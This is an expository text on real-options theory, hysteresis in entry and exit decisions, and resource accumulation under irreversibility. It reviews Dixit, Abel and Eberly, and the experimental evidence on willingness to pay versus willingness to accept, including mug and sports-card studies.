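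If the same plant rusted, the firm would have to pay 11 to return. By Dixit's equations, it would keep producing until the price fell to 0.61 and would then lose the plant. So a firm that can store its plant stops using it sooner but owns it for longer. Cheap storage weakens Dixit's result about running at a loss, since the firm no longer has to produce to avoid paying for a new plant, but it strengthens the reason to keep the plant. If storage were free and the plant had no resale value, the firm would never have a reason to give it up.

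The cost of keeping an unused resource therefore matters a great deal. Sødal reports figures that Dixit and Pindyck used for a medium-sized oil tanker. The ship costs nine times as much as a year's operation, and operating it costs almost nine times as much as storing it. Storing such a ship can be the best policy in a slump, but it would no longer be if storage cost 40 per cent more.

If an agent can get a resource back at little cost, k is low and the agent risks little by giving it up, so the triggers for acquiring and giving up the resource move closer together. A good resale price has the same effect, but cheap storage does not. In *Hysteresis Effects under CIR Interest Rates*, Dias and Shackleton (2010) consider an investment that pays a fixed income while interest rates fluctuate. If the firm can recover its whole outlay, it invests and sells at the same interest rate.

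### Delay, trend and prices that return to normal

Volatility moves the two triggers apart, but some other factors move both in the same direction. One is a delay between deciding to acquire a resource and being able to use it. With an entry cost of 1 and Dixit's other central values, Sødal finds an entry trigger of 1.24 and an exit trigger of 0.83. If a firm must wait six years between deciding to enter and starting production, the triggers fall to 1.15 and 0.79. The firm commits sooner to reduce the risk of missing a period of high prices while the plant is under construction, and it leaves later because it would face the same delay if it wanted to return.

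Bar-Ilan and Strange, who introduced such delays into Dixit's model, reported that even moderate uncertainty could lower the entry trigger below its level under certainty. Sødal found that their figures resulted from a technical error. When calculated correctly, uncertainty always raises the entry trigger in this example, though by much less than without the delay. Delay also has little effect on the trigger for expensive assets. A three-year wait for a new oil tanker lowers the price at which a firm should order one by only 1.2 per cent.

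An agent that expects a resource to become more valuable will also acquire it more readily and give it up less readily. If the firm in Dixit's central case expects the price to rise by 1 per cent a year on average, its triggers fall to about 1.39 and 0.72. An expected decline would raise them. These effects come from the agent's forecast and would exist even without uncertainty.

Many prices tend to return to a normal level, which economists call mean reversion. This has two opposing effects. First, a firm has a reason to stay when the price is low and a reason not to enter when it is high, because either price is probably temporary. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* gives a general result of this kind, in which more persistent shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave and narrow the range for marginal ones. Second, mean reversion keeps the price from moving far, which reduces the value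 of waiting. Tvedt (2022), in *Optimal Entry and Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty and the Impact of Mean Reversion*, separates the effect on expected income from the effect on the variance of prices, and finds that a high variance strengthens hysteresis.

Economists disagree about how much mean reversion matters. *The effect of mean reversion on investment under uncertainty* starts from Hassett and Metcalf's argument that the effects on investment should nearly cancel, because mean reversion brings the entry trigger closer but also makes the price less likely to reach it. *The effect of mean reversion on entry and exit decisions under uncertainty* concludes instead that mean reversion significantly affects both entry and exit, and that a random walk is a poor substitute for a mean-reverting price.

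Part of the disagreement may depend on the method of comparison. Bertolosi and colleagues fit a random walk to a mean-reverting price so that both have similar averages and spreads over periods of up to 30 years. In their high-volatility case, with a production cost of 1.7, a firm facing the mean-reverting price suspends production at 1.36 and resumes at 2.16. With the fitted random walk, it suspends at 1.46 and resumes at 2.00. Both versions have a range of inaction, which here is somewhat wider under mean reversion.

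The exit trigger can lie above the level given by the ordinary rule. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied a firm paying for research with unpredictable results. As in Dixit's model, the firm waits longer to start than the ordinary rule would suggest, but it may also stop earlier, sometimes while it still expects a profit. Continuing the research requires further spending that the firm can postpone, so the value of waiting can be a reason to give up a resource of this kind.

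## What turns reluctance to trade into net accumulation

Within a range of inaction, an agent's holdings stay as they are. They grow only if the agent finds acquiring resources more attractive than giving them up, or if it receives windfalls, which are resources that arrive at little or no cost and without a plan to obtain them. Uncertainty alone does not determine which way holdings move. The chance to buy later discourages acquiring today, while the chance to sell later encourages it. Abel and colleagues therefore find that an uncertain agent may acquire more or less than a certain one, depending on whether buying or selling will be harder later.

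### Buying later and selling later

In a two-period model, a firm chooses how much capital to install today. Next period it learns how profitable capital has become, and it can then buy more at a price B or sell some at a lower price S. Each additional unit earns less than the one before, so the firm will buy more if its last unit would earn more than B, sell if that unit would earn less than S, and otherwise do nothing.

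Let R be what the last unit will earn next period. If R turns out to be below S, the firm sells the unit and gets S instead. If R is above B, already owning the unit saves the firm only B, because it could have bought one at that price. So next period's value of having one more unit is R, but never less than S or more than B. Its average is

E[R] + E[max(S − R, 0)] − E[max(R − B, 0)].

The middle term is the value of the option to sell, and the last is the value of the option to buy. To get the unit's value today, the firm multiplies this average by the discount factor β and adds what the unit earns in the meantime. It invests until that value falls to today's price.

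The table gives the average for a unit that earns 6 or 4 with equal chance and for a riskier unit that earns 10 or 0.

| What the firm can do next period | Earns 6 or 4 | Earns 10 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buy nor sell | 5 | 5 |
| Sell at 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Buy at 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Sell at 3 or buy at 7 | 5 | 5 |

With the small spread, the firm never uses either option. The larger spread raises the unit's value by 1.5 if the firm can only sell later, and lowers it by 1.5 if the firm can only buy later. When the firm can do both, the effects cancel, but only because the resale price of 3 and the purchase price of 7 are equally far from 5. If the resale price were 1, the unit with the larger spread would be worth 4. If the purchase price were 9 instead, it would be worth 6.

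Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, use this result to argue that firms delay investing because they will still be able to invest later. A common account of real options instead attributes the delay to irreversibility, but irreversibility only removes the option to sell, which would have encouraged the firm to invest now. Most formal models assume both that investment is completely irreversible and that waiting is free, so they cannot separate the two conditions. In practice, a firm may have few chances to buy later, for example if land or mineral reserves are running out or a government issues only a limited number of licences.

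When the computing agent can trade in both weeks, it will pay at most 35 credits for an allocation and accept no less than 55, so at the market price of 50 it neither buys nor sells. Suppose the provider announces that it will sell no more allocations after today, though it will still take them back next week on the usual terms. An agent without an allocation now gains nothing by waiting, so it will pay up to 60. An agent with an allocation can no longer buy it back after selling, so it will accept no less than 70. At 50 credits, agents without an allocation now buy one, and agents that already have one keep it.

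If the provider instead keeps selling but nobody will buy an unwanted allocation next week, the willingness to pay falls to 20 credits and the willingness to accept falls to 30. At a price of 50 credits, agents with an allocation sell it and agents without one do not buy. Today's price and the agent's beliefs about the second job are the same in all three cases.

### Prices that change while the agent waits

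More often the terms of trade get worse gradually. Other firms use up the best land or deposits, which raises the purchase price, or equipment becomes obsolete, which lowers the resale price. Dixit and Pindyck calculate the effect on a firm that faces very volatile demand and can buy capacity at 3 per unit and sell it at 1. The triggers in the table are values of an index of demand.

| Expected change in prices, per year | Firm adds capacity at | Firm sells capacity at |
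|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59 | 0.098 |
| Purchase price rises by 20% | 3.07 | 0.084 |
| Resale price falls by 20% | 6.72 | 0.246 |
| Both | 3.14 | 0.201 |

A rising purchase price lowers both triggers, so the firm buys much sooner and sells slightly later, and both changes increase its holdings. If the price will rise fast enough, the firm does better to buy capital right away while it is cheap. A falling resale price raises both triggers, and the firm sells when demand is still two and a half times the level at which it would otherwise have sold.

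The firm's purchases depend almost entirely on future purchase prices, and its sales depend mainly on future resale prices. The conditions that trigger buying and selling are so far apart that a firm about to buy is unlikely to want to sell for a very long time. When both prices are changing, the range in which the firm neither buys nor sells is narrower at first than it would be with fixed prices, but it widens every year, and purchases and sales become rarer.

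An expected shortage is thus a reason to accumulate, but like an upward trend in Dixit's model, it works through the agent's forecast.

### Resources that will probably be a burden

Uncertainty separately contributes to net accumulation when a resource's expected value is zero or negative. Suppose an agent can acquire a resource for free. Holding it for one period costs 1, after which the agent learns whether it is worth 10 (probability 0.3) or −6 (probability 0.7). A negative value might represent equipment that comes with a repair contract. The discount factor is 0.9.

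The resource's average value is −1.2. If the agent had to live with whatever it found, taking the resource would be worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1.2), or −2.08. But if it has free disposal, it will drop the resource after bad news and lose nothing more, so taking it is worth

−1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0) = 1.7.

The agent should therefore take the resource, or keep it if it already has it, even though it will probably throw it away next period.

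If disposal costs 4, the agent pays 4 after bad news rather than bear a loss of 6. Taking the resource is now worth −1 + 0.9 × (3 − 2.8), or −0.82, so the agent should refuse it. It should accept only if disposal costs less than about 2.70. An agent that already has the resource would have to pay 4 to drop it today, so it keeps the resource and loses only 0.82 on average. A disposal cost thus makes an agent more selective about what it takes and slower to get rid of what it has.

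Suppose instead that disposal is free and the agent can buy the resource back next period at a price b. If it gives the resource up now, it will buy it back only after good news, so giving up is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × (10 − b), or 2.7 − 0.27b. This is more than the 1.7 from keeping the resource if b is below about 3.70. Below that price, the agent should give the resource up, because it saves the holding cost for certain and will probably never need to pay b.

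These figures assume that the agent learns the truth after one period. If the agent has only some chance of learning it each period, and pays the holding cost until it does, taking the resource with free disposal is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 0.37. An agent that stores resources and never examines them gets no option value from them.

### When giving up is the costly direction

*A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (Abel and Eberly, 1994) models a firm that can invest at any time and in any amount. The firm may face a resale price below the purchase price, an adjustment cost that rises with the size of the trade, and a fixed cost whenever it trades. Its decision depends on q, the value to the firm of one more unit of installed capital. The firm buys if q is above an upper critical value, sells if q is below a lower one, and does nothing in between. *Optimal Investment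 with Costly Reversibility* describes this range of inaction in terms of two costs of using capital, one for purchases and one for sales.

In the model, q is always positive because more capital always means more profit. So if the lower critical value is negative, the firm never sells, and an outside observer would think it could not. This happens whenever selling any amount would cost more than it brings in. But a resource with a high carrying cost can have a negative q, and then an agent may do better to pay someone to take it away.

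The cost of acquiring a resource and the cost of giving it up affect average holdings differently. *Labor Turnover Costs and Average Labor Demand* (1992) examines firms that know exactly how demand for their workers will change. Firing costs may well raise a firm's average employment, even when hiring costs reduce it.

One reason is timing. Suppose a firm will have to pay 4 to dismiss a worker in ten years. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, that cost counts for only about 1.4 when the firm decides whether to hire, and the firm never pays it if the worker resigns first. When the firm decides whether to dismiss the worker ten years later, it faces the full 4. The cost therefore discourages dismissal more than it discourages hiring.

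The same reasoning applies to any resource that is cheap to acquire and expensive to release, if the agent discounts the future. Patience widens the gap between an agent's buying and selling prices, but it also makes the agent give more weight to a distant release cost when deciding whether to acquire, so a patient agent that is reluctant to sell is also cautious about buying.

### A firm that can buy but never sell

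*The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (Abel and Eberly, 1995) examines how these forces balance over many years. It compares two firms that start with no capital. One can buy and sell capital at the same price at any time, while the other can buy at that price but never sell. Capital never wears out, and demand for the firms' output grows on average but fluctuates randomly.

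The firm that cannot sell its capital buys another unit only when the unit's current earnings are higher than a firm that can sell would require. Abel and Eberly call this the user-cost effect, and it makes the firm that cannot sell smaller at first. When demand later falls, that firm is left with capital it would like to sell, which they call the hangover effect. Its capital depends on the highest demand it has faced so far, rather than on demand today, as it would if the firm could sell.

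The ratio of the two firms' expected capital is C × H. C measures the user-cost effect and lies between about 0.37 and 1. H measures the hangover effect. It begins at 1 and in the long run reaches

H = 1 + σ²/(2μ),

where μ is the average growth rate of demand and σ is its volatility. The model applies only if growth is more than half of σ², so H is always less than 2.

Either effect can be larger. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, growth of 2.5 per cent and volatility of 20 per cent, C is 0.67 and H is 1.8. The firm that cannot sell has on average 1.204 times as much capital in the long run as the firm that can. With growth of 9 per cent and volatility of 42 per cent, C is 0.43, H is 1.98 and the ratio is 0.858. More uncertainty strengthens both effects, so it can move the ratio in either direction.

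Faster growth lowers the ratio. It weakens both effects, but the hangover more, since a growing firm soon finds a use for its surplus. A higher interest rate raises the ratio, because the firm gives less weight to later periods when it will want to sell and cannot. Abel and Eberly point out that the excess capital does not reflect "any failure of rationality". The firm bought it when demand was high and would make the same choice again with the same information.

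Earlier work by Bentolila and Bertola seemed to show that irreversibility always raises long-run holdings. Abel and Eberly attribute the difference from their own result to how Bentolila and Bertola calculated the average, which was to multiply a given level of demand by the average ratio of holdings to demand. This overstates average holdings because the ratio is highest when demand is low. Abel and Eberly do find that a firm that cannot sell has more capital per worker on average. Someone who compared a firm's resources with its current activity could therefore conclude that it was accumulating, even if it held less in total than a firm free to sell.

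The user-cost effect arises because the firm has to pay for its capital. If it received the capital free, it would have no purchase to postpone, and only the hangover effect would remain. Windfalls matter to the argument because they remove the caution about acquiring resources but leave the reluctance to give them up.

Data on firms most directly support slower changes in capital. Baley and Blanco (2024) used records of individual firms' investment to estimate the gap between purchase and resale prices. They found that the resulting irreversibility doubles the persistence of fluctuations in capital, so unusually high or low levels last longer.

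### Keeping count of holdings

A simple account shows when slow trading leads to growth:

expected change in holdings = accepted gains − accepted releases − decay.

Decay includes wear, expiry and anything else that removes resources without a decision by the agent. In the earlier example, a good is worth 10 or 0 with equal chance, and a hedging agent that could not reverse a trade would pay at most 0.91 to buy it and accept no less than 9.09 to sell it. For simplicity, we treat both prices as fixed for every unit, although they would change as the agent learned more, as its holdings grew, or if chances to trade became rarer.

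Opportunities to buy or sell often arrive at random. Dixit and Pindyck mention forestry companies that wait for a government to auction land, and specialised equipment that attracts a buyer only occasionally. Suppose that in each period there is a 0.2 chance that someone offers to sell the agent one unit and a separate 0.2 chance that someone offers to buy one. Each offer is equally likely to be at any price between 0 and 10.

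The hedging agent accepts about one in eleven offers to sell it a unit and, while it has any units, about one in eleven offers to buy one. Before decay, it gains 0.018 units per period and gives up the same amount, so its expected change is zero. An agent certain that the good is worth 5 accepts half of the offers of each kind, and its expected change is also zero. But the hedging agent keeps its units longer. With one unit, it waits about 55 periods on average for an acceptable offer to buy, compared with 10 for the certain agent.

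Holdings grow only when the terms for acquiring units are better than the terms for giving them up. The table shows the expected change per period, before decay, for agents that have at least one unit.

| Terms of the offers | Hedging agent | Agent certain the value is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and releases both priced from 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gains priced from 0 to 2, releases from 0 to 10 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
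| Gains free, releases priced from 0 to 10 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| Gains free, releases without payment | +0.20 | +0.20 |

If gains are free and nobody pays for releases, the hedging agent takes every unit that comes and never gives one up, so its holdings grow by 0.2 units per period. If 2 per cent of holdings decay each period, growth slows as holdings increase and stops at 10 units, when decay removes 0.2 units per period. Uncertainty adds nothing to accumulation under these conditions, because the certain agent would also take free gains and refuse to give away something worth 5, so its holdings would level off at 10 too.

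Reluctance to trade contributes to net accumulation when gains are free and buyers pay for releases. The certain agent sells half the time, and its holdings level off at 5 units, while the hedging agent's reach about 9. The effect reverses when units cost between 0 and 2, because the certain agent buys every one and the hedging agent refuses those that cost more than 0.91, which is over half of them. The hedging agent's holdings grow faster than the certain agent's only if the highest price of a gain is below about 1.5.

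Changing the odds gives a similar result. If the good has a four-in-five chance of being worth 10, the hedging agent buys at up to 2.86 and sells at 9.76 or more. With gains and releases both priced from 0 to 10, its holdings grow by 0.05 per period, compared with 0.12 for an agent certain that the value is 8. If the chance is one in five, its holdings shrink by 0.05 per period, compared with 0.12 for an agent certain that the value is 2. In both cases, the gap between the buying and selling prices more than halves the rate at which holdings change.

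Resources like the one with an average value of −1.2 contribute most clearly to accumulation. Suppose that one arrives with a probability of 0.2 each period, and that acquisition and disposal are both free. An agent that acts on the average value refuses them all, while the hedging agent takes them all, examines each for a period and keeps the 30 per cent that prove valuable. The hedging agent gains an average of 0.06 lasting units per period, and its stock of these levels off at 3 if they decay at 2 per cent per period. An agent that could recognise the valuable resources immediately would keep just as many, so the hedging agent's only extra units, compared with that agent's, are those it is still examining.

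Uncertainty itself therefore leads the agent to keep things that look useless on average, and to hold them for longer. If storage is almost free and the agent never learns which things are useful, it may go on holding all of them.

### Gains that arrive by mistake

An agent can end up with a windfall by placing the same order twice, forgetting to cancel a subscription, or reserving resources for a job that finishes early. If it then decides what to do with the surplus by asking whether to give it up, it applies its high selling price, even though it would never have paid to acquire that much.

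Suppose a software fault makes the computing agent buy an allocation for 50 credits when it has none. The agent would not have chosen to pay more than 35, but once it has the allocation, it will not sell it for less than 55, so it keeps it. If a fault instead makes the agent sell its allocation for 50, it will not buy another at that price, because 50 is above 35. In both cases, the agent is right not to reverse the mistaken trade.

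Random mistakes can still lead to growth, because an agent can lose by mistake only what it already has. Suppose an agent starts with nothing and has a 0.05 chance per period of gaining one unit by mistake, while each unit it holds has a 0.01 chance per period of being lost by mistake. If the market price always lies inside its range of inaction, it never trades on purpose. Its holdings grow until accidental losses balance accidental gains, which happens at 5 units on average. An agent certain that the good was worth slightly less than the market price would sell each accidental gain and stay near zero.

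The result depends on how often accidental gains and losses occur. If accidental gains were rarer or losses more common, the average would be lower, and an agent that started with many units would lose most of them. The agent accumulates resources without planning to, because it acquires them by mistake and then keeps them while it stays within the range of inaction. Whether such an agent is reasoning well is a separate question, which depends on whether its selling price reflects real costs and real prospects of learning.

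### What stops holdings from growing

Decay sets a ceiling on holdings in the examples above, but growth often stops sooner because each new unit is worth less than the last. A company with three spare servers gains little from a fourth. Dixit and Pindyck also consider a firm whose purchases use up a limited supply, so that each unit costs more than the one before. The more capacity the firm has, the higher demand must be before it adds more. The resale price can also fall below zero, for instance if a mine owner must pay to restore the land.

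Carrying costs work the same way if they rise with the amount the agent holds. In the example with an average value of −1.2, the agent will take another such resource as long as holding it for a period costs less than 2.70. An agent running short of storage, money or attention eventually reaches that limit and should then start dropping the units with the worst prospects.

Bad news reduces holdings. Seven in ten of those resources turn out to have negative value, and the agent discards them at once if disposal is free. News can also remove the reason to wait without changing the average value. If the agent learns that a good is worth exactly 5, the lowest price it will accept for that good falls from 9.09 to 5.

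Other parties can also change the terms. A supplier that reliably sells on demand makes stockpiling pointless, as the buy-back threshold of 3.70 illustrates. A buyer can offer more than the agent's selling price. A company can charge for storage, or grant less next time if resources sit idle, and an agent that anticipates this will release them earlier.

A company can also make allocations expire unless the agent pays to renew them. An agent facing a renewal fee of 50 credits is in the same position as one that has no allocation and must decide whether to buy. Although it would refuse to sell an allocation for 50, the most it will pay for one today is 35, so it lets the allocation lapse and waits to see whether the second job comes.

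## Evidence from buyers, sellers and firms

Sellers usually ask for more than buyers will pay, one of the most reliable results in experimental economics. A hedging agent would behave this way under some conditions, but so would people who are simply attached to what they own. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to vary something that matters to only one of them, such as how easily a trader can postpone or undo a trade.

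### Tokens and mugs

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, ran a series of markets with 44 students at Cornell University. In the first three, half the students owned a token. Each student knew how much cash the experimenters would give them for one, and the amounts varied. Because the tokens were assigned at random, about half should have changed hands. Over the three markets, the students were predicted to make 33 trades, and they made 33.

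The experimenters then gave half the students university coffee mugs, which the campus bookstore sold for $6, and ran four more markets under the same rules. They expected eleven trades in each market, but the students made four, one, two and two. The median seller wanted $5.25, and the median buyer would pay no more than $2.75. Habits of haggling or the trouble of trading can't explain why so few mugs were traded, because they would have reduced trade in tokens too. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices didn't close as the students gained practice.

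A later experiment tested whether it was the buyers or the sellers who were reluctant to trade. The researchers divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a mug and said whether they would sell it at each price on a list. Buyers said whether they would buy one at each price. Choosers had no mug and chose between a mug and that much cash at each price. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. When the researchers repeated this with 117 students and left the price tags on the mugs, the values were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00.

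Kahneman and his co-authors concluded that this was the endowment effect and that it begins as soon as people own something. They attributed it to loss aversion, arguing that a seller experiences giving up the mug as a loss, while a chooser who takes the cash only forgoes a gain. They also cited an experiment by Knetsch that involved no money. Among students who received a mug and could swap it for a chocolate bar, 89 per cent ended up with the mug, compared with 10 per cent of those who received the chocolate first and 56 per cent of a class that could choose freely. In informal trials, the effect seemed weaker when people had only a right to receive the good later.

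### Can options explain the price of a mug?

Zhao and Kling argue that the same results fit an option account. A token's value is certain, so its owner has nothing to learn by waiting. But a student may be unsure what a mug is worth to her, and she can look at other mugs after the experiment.

They also give the choosers an option. A chooser who takes the cash can still buy a mug later, so her $3.12 understates what she thinks the mug is worth on average. On this reading, the option to wait lowers the buyers' price by at least $0.25 and raises the sellers' price by at most $4.00. If the choosers' option is worth $1, the mug's average value is $4.12, the buyers' discount is $1.25 and the sellers' premium is $3.00. But the discount and the premium add up to $4.25 whatever the choosers' option is worth, so the three medians don't provide a test of the account.

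A more serious difficulty is that a hedging agent would name the same price as a seller and as a chooser. In either role, an agent who takes the cash ends up with the same money, no mug, and the option to buy one later at the same shop. An agent who prefers the mug ends up with a mug and the same chances of reselling it. Zhao and Kling get a different answer because they let the seller who keeps the mug sell it later, but assume that the chooser who takes one has almost no chance of doing so. Without some such difference in opportunities or beliefs, options cannot explain the $4.00 gap between sellers' and choosers' prices.

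Zhao and Kling also discuss an experiment by Bateman and colleagues with cans of Coke and chocolates. When people answered in money, the amount they wanted for not receiving the goods did not differ significantly from the amount owners wanted for giving them up. An option account predicts this result, but in the mug experiments the choosers' valuations were close to the buyers'.

### A bitter drink and a cafeteria lunch

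If the gap comes from uncertainty that people expect to resolve, it should shrink as they learn. Coursey, Brookshire and colleagues (1986), in *Experimental Methods for Assessing Environmental Benefits*, describe an experiment with an ounce of a harmless but very bitter liquid. Buyers paid to avoid holding it in their mouths for 20 seconds, and sellers accepted money to do it. Participants named a price after hearing a description, named another after tasting a few drops, and then took part in repeated auctions. The sellers' prices began far above the buyers' but fell over the rounds until the difference was no longer statistically significant. In a second version, either everyone in a group tasted the liquid or nobody did, and the sellers' prices fell but stayed significantly higher than the buyers'.

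Zhao and Kling attribute this to learning. The organisers posted the price after each round, so participants could see how others valued the experience. Participants could also ask for another round, up to a limit of ten. Zhao and Kling observed from the published chart that buying and selling prices were close in the sessions that participants chose to end early and far apart in the two that reached the limit, as they would expect if people stop when they have little left to learn. But the evidence is thin because only two sessions reached the limit, and Zhao and Kling acknowledge that the posted prices may instead have acted as anchors and pulled everyone's bids together.

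Kahneman and colleagues dispute that the gap closed. By their account, the median seller's final price was still 2.6 times the median buyer's, and the final bids would have allowed only nine trades where sixteen were expected. They also point out that the first prices in the bitter-drink experiment were hypothetical, whereas every round of their mug markets could count for real money. Some of what looked like learning may have come from the switch from hypothetical to real payments.

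Knetsch and Sinden asked people entering an office cafeteria to buy or sell a lunch, and found no significant difference between buying and selling prices. Zhao and Kling note that hungry people gain little from waiting, so their option to wait is worth almost nothing. But Mueser and Dow (1997), in *Experimental Evidence on the Divergence Between Measures of Willingness to Pay*, explain a similar finding by the fact that people who eat in a cafeteria every day know what a lunch there is worth to them. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to offer hungry people an unfamiliar lunch.

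### Uncertainty without waiting

Mueser and Dow gave students questionnaires about imaginary purchases and sales. In a class of 32, the average selling price of a $5 bill was 6 per cent above the average buying price. For a certificate exchangeable for $6 elsewhere on campus, the difference was 14 per cent. They used the variation in students' answers as a rough measure of uncertainty, and found that the gap tended to be larger for objects with greater uncertainty.

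A gap that grows with uncertainty is consistent with at least three theories, so it does not show that people were valuing the chance to wait. Mueser and Dow's own explanation is that an offer carries information. If someone is willing to sell you a thing, it may be worth less than you thought, and if someone wants to buy yours, it may be worth more. Loss aversion also predicts a gap that widens with uncertainty, under the formula from Neilson and colleagues that gave the same prices as waiting in an earlier example.

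Neilson and his co-authors tested their predictions on 369 people, who bought and sold coupons that the experimenters would redeem for money. Some coupons could be worth anything within a range, which the researchers call value uncertainty. Others paid either a fixed prize or nothing, which they call outcome uncertainty. When the range was 0.31 to 0.50, people asked on average 0.020 more as sellers than they offered as buyers. When it was 0.11 to 0.70, with the same average, the difference was 0.044, though the increase was only marginally significant.

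The participants learned nothing more before trading and had no later chance to do so, so an option account predicts no gap. Loss aversion could produce one, but no single degree of it fitted all the results. The results for coupons with a one-in-ten chance of a prize implied that people weighed losses only 2 per cent more heavily than gains, while the results for those with the narrow range implied 51 per cent.

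Other participants could reverse a trade for a fee once they knew what the coupon was worth. Neilson and colleagues report that this right closed the gap for coupons with a range of values, but had no significant effect for coupons that paid either a prize or nothing. The first result is uncertain because the study's test statistics don't match its printed averages and standard errors. The reported statistics are 3.4 for the narrow range and 2.0 for the wide one, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance, but the averages and standard errors imply only about 1.4 and 0.1.

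The sizes of the changes are also puzzling. The fee for reversing was about 70 per cent of the most a trader could lose on a trade at the average price, so the right to reverse was worth little. For a risk-neutral trader, that right should have changed the gap by about 0.004 with the narrow range and 0.014 with the wide one. The reported changes were 0.058 and 0.013, so only the wide-range result is close to the prediction.

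### Making it easier to wait or to go back

A more direct test varies how hard it is to delay or undo a trade. Zhao and Kling presented experimental evidence for the option account in 2001. In the fullest test, Kling and colleagues later recruited 90 people at a sports-card show, where traders know the goods but are often unsure what a card will be worth.

The researchers gave each of 41 people a 1983 Cal Ripken Jr. baseball card with a book value of about $12 and asked for their lowest selling price. They gave each of the other 49 people $12, so that buyers and sellers were about equally well off, and asked for their highest buying price. An auction with real trades gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Participants then said what they planned to do with the card and rated how hard it would be to buy or sell one later, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (almost impossible).

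| Participants | Average buying price | Average selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $7.46 | $12.37 |
| Planned to keep the card | $7.00 | $15.39 |
| Planned to sell or trade it | $7.67 | $10.00 |
| Thought reversing harder than delaying | $5.84 | $13.33 |
| Thought reversing easier than delaying | $13.93 | $6.25 |

In the last row, where people thought they could undo the trade more easily than postpone it, buyers offered more than twice what sellers asked. The option account predicts this reversal, unlike an account based simply on attachment to one's possessions. The researchers warn against making too much of it, because people were grouped by their own answers and the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, someone who badly wants a card may also be inclined to think that another will be hard to find. And among those who thought delaying and reversing equally hard,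 sellers still asked more than buyers offered, although the theory predicts no difference.

In their second experiment, Kling and her co-authors varied the conditions of sale. They gave each of 112 people an unopened pack of cards that sold for about $3 and asked for the lowest price they would accept for it. The 55 people who received no further offer asked for $4.66 on average. Another 32 could buy the pack back a week later at the price they had sold it for, and they asked for $3.23, 31 per cent less. A third group of 25 could use the experimenters' table the following week to try to sell the pack if they had kept it. They asked for $3.98, but the effect was not statistically significant.

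The buy-back guarantee is the best evidence that people consider how hard a trade is to reverse, because the experimenters decided who received it. It doesn't rule out attachment, since an owner who can get a thing back may also feel its loss less. The result for the table fits the theory less well. Kling and colleagues' hypothesis implies that an easier sale next week should raise the price people ask today, because it makes keeping the pack more attractive. But the people who could use the table asked for less than those who received no further offer. The researchers nevertheless describe this result as consistent in direction with their hypothesis.

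Studies of buyers alone give mixed results. Corrigan (2004), in *Is the Experimental Auction a Dynamic Market?*, asked 60 students to bid for university mugs with a price tag of $5.95. Those who thought a mug would be harder to resell than to buy later bid $2.26 on average, and those who thought the opposite bid $3.86. Corrigan also cites a contrary result from Lusk (2003), in *An Experimental Test of the Commitment Cost Theory*. Bazzani, Caputo and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Commitment Cost Theory in Choice Experiments*, offered people real purchases with a chance to get information now or later, or to reverse the transaction. They concluded that these opportunities can affect people's choices.

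### Why the theory still needed an anomaly

Kling, List and Zhao wrote in *The WTP/WTA Disparity* (2003), an earlier version of the sports-card study, that the option account could adequately explain the gap. By 2010 they had qualified this, saying it helped to explain the gap when combined with "a simple behavioral anomaly".

They needed the addition because their model produces a gap only if buyers and sellers face, or expect, different costs of trading later. At the card show, the two groups expected different costs of selling. Buyers rated the difficulty of selling a card later at 2.41, while sellers rated it at 1.96. Their ratings for the difficulty of buying one later were almost identical, at 1.55 and 1.56. A buyer who expects trouble reselling will offer less, and a seller who thinks she can easily sell next week will hold out for more.

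Chance determined who was a buyer and who was a seller, so nothing about the market justified the difference. Kling and colleagues suggest that people may adopt beliefs that make their current position look good, or that they may rely too much on recent experience, which for the sellers included having just made an offer to sell.

The difference was significant among people who traded at fewer than six shows a year, but not among those who traded at more. The number of years spent attending shows had no such effect, which suggests that trading itself produces the correction. This would help explain why some experiments find a smaller gap among practised traders.

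But the study asked only people who planned to sell or trade the card how hard it would be to sell. The gap between buying and selling prices was $2.33 for this group and $8.39 for people who planned to keep the card. The study therefore has no data from the group with the larger gap on the belief that is meant to explain it.

### Firms that stay in a market

In Dixit's model of the option account, uncertainty delays a firm's exit from a market only if returning would be expensive.

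O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk Costs, Uncertainty and Market Exit*, found that uncertainty made firms less likely to leave an industry, but only where sunk costs were substantial. Managers who merely hated to write off past spending would have no obvious reason to hesitate more when the future was uncertain. But firms with large sunk costs may differ from other firms in ways that also affect exit, and it is hard to judge from data on actual exits whether the firms that stayed were right to do so.

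Laboratory experiments can control uncertainty directly. In *Hysteresis and Uncertainty*, Bragger and colleagues (1998) found that people took longer to give up a failing investment when its results were more variable. The theory predicts such a delay, because variable results take longer to interpret. But the delay is not necessarily well timed, since people can wait for news and still wait too long.

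### How much of the gap comes from options

Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, combined studies that had measured buying and selling prices for the same good. On average, the selling price was 3.28 times the buying price, and for environmental goods it was 6.23 times. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods, for people who had experience valuing the good in real markets or repeated trials, and when the method gave people a reason to answer honestly. Weak methods and hypothetical payments did not fully explain the gap.

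The gap is smaller for health care. *Valuing healthcare goods and services* covers 13 papers, in which the ratio of average selling to average buying prices ranged from 0.60 to 4.01, with a mean of 1.73. Data on individual participants from six of the papers gave a ratio of 1.86.

These patterns are compatible with option value, since people usually know less about an environmental good than about a chocolate bar, and experience leaves them less to learn. But experience also teaches people how an auction works, and may weaken their attachment to things they trade. The averages cannot separate these effects, and no experiment has measured how much of the gap is due to each cause.

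The guarantee at the card show gives the largest estimate of how much option value contributes to the premium sellers ask. If the pack was worth about its $3 shop price to its owners, they asked for a premium of $1.66 without the guarantee and only $0.23 with it, so the right to buy back removed most of the premium. This probably overstates the role of options, because even owners who wanted no premium would ask for less if they had a free right to buy the pack back.

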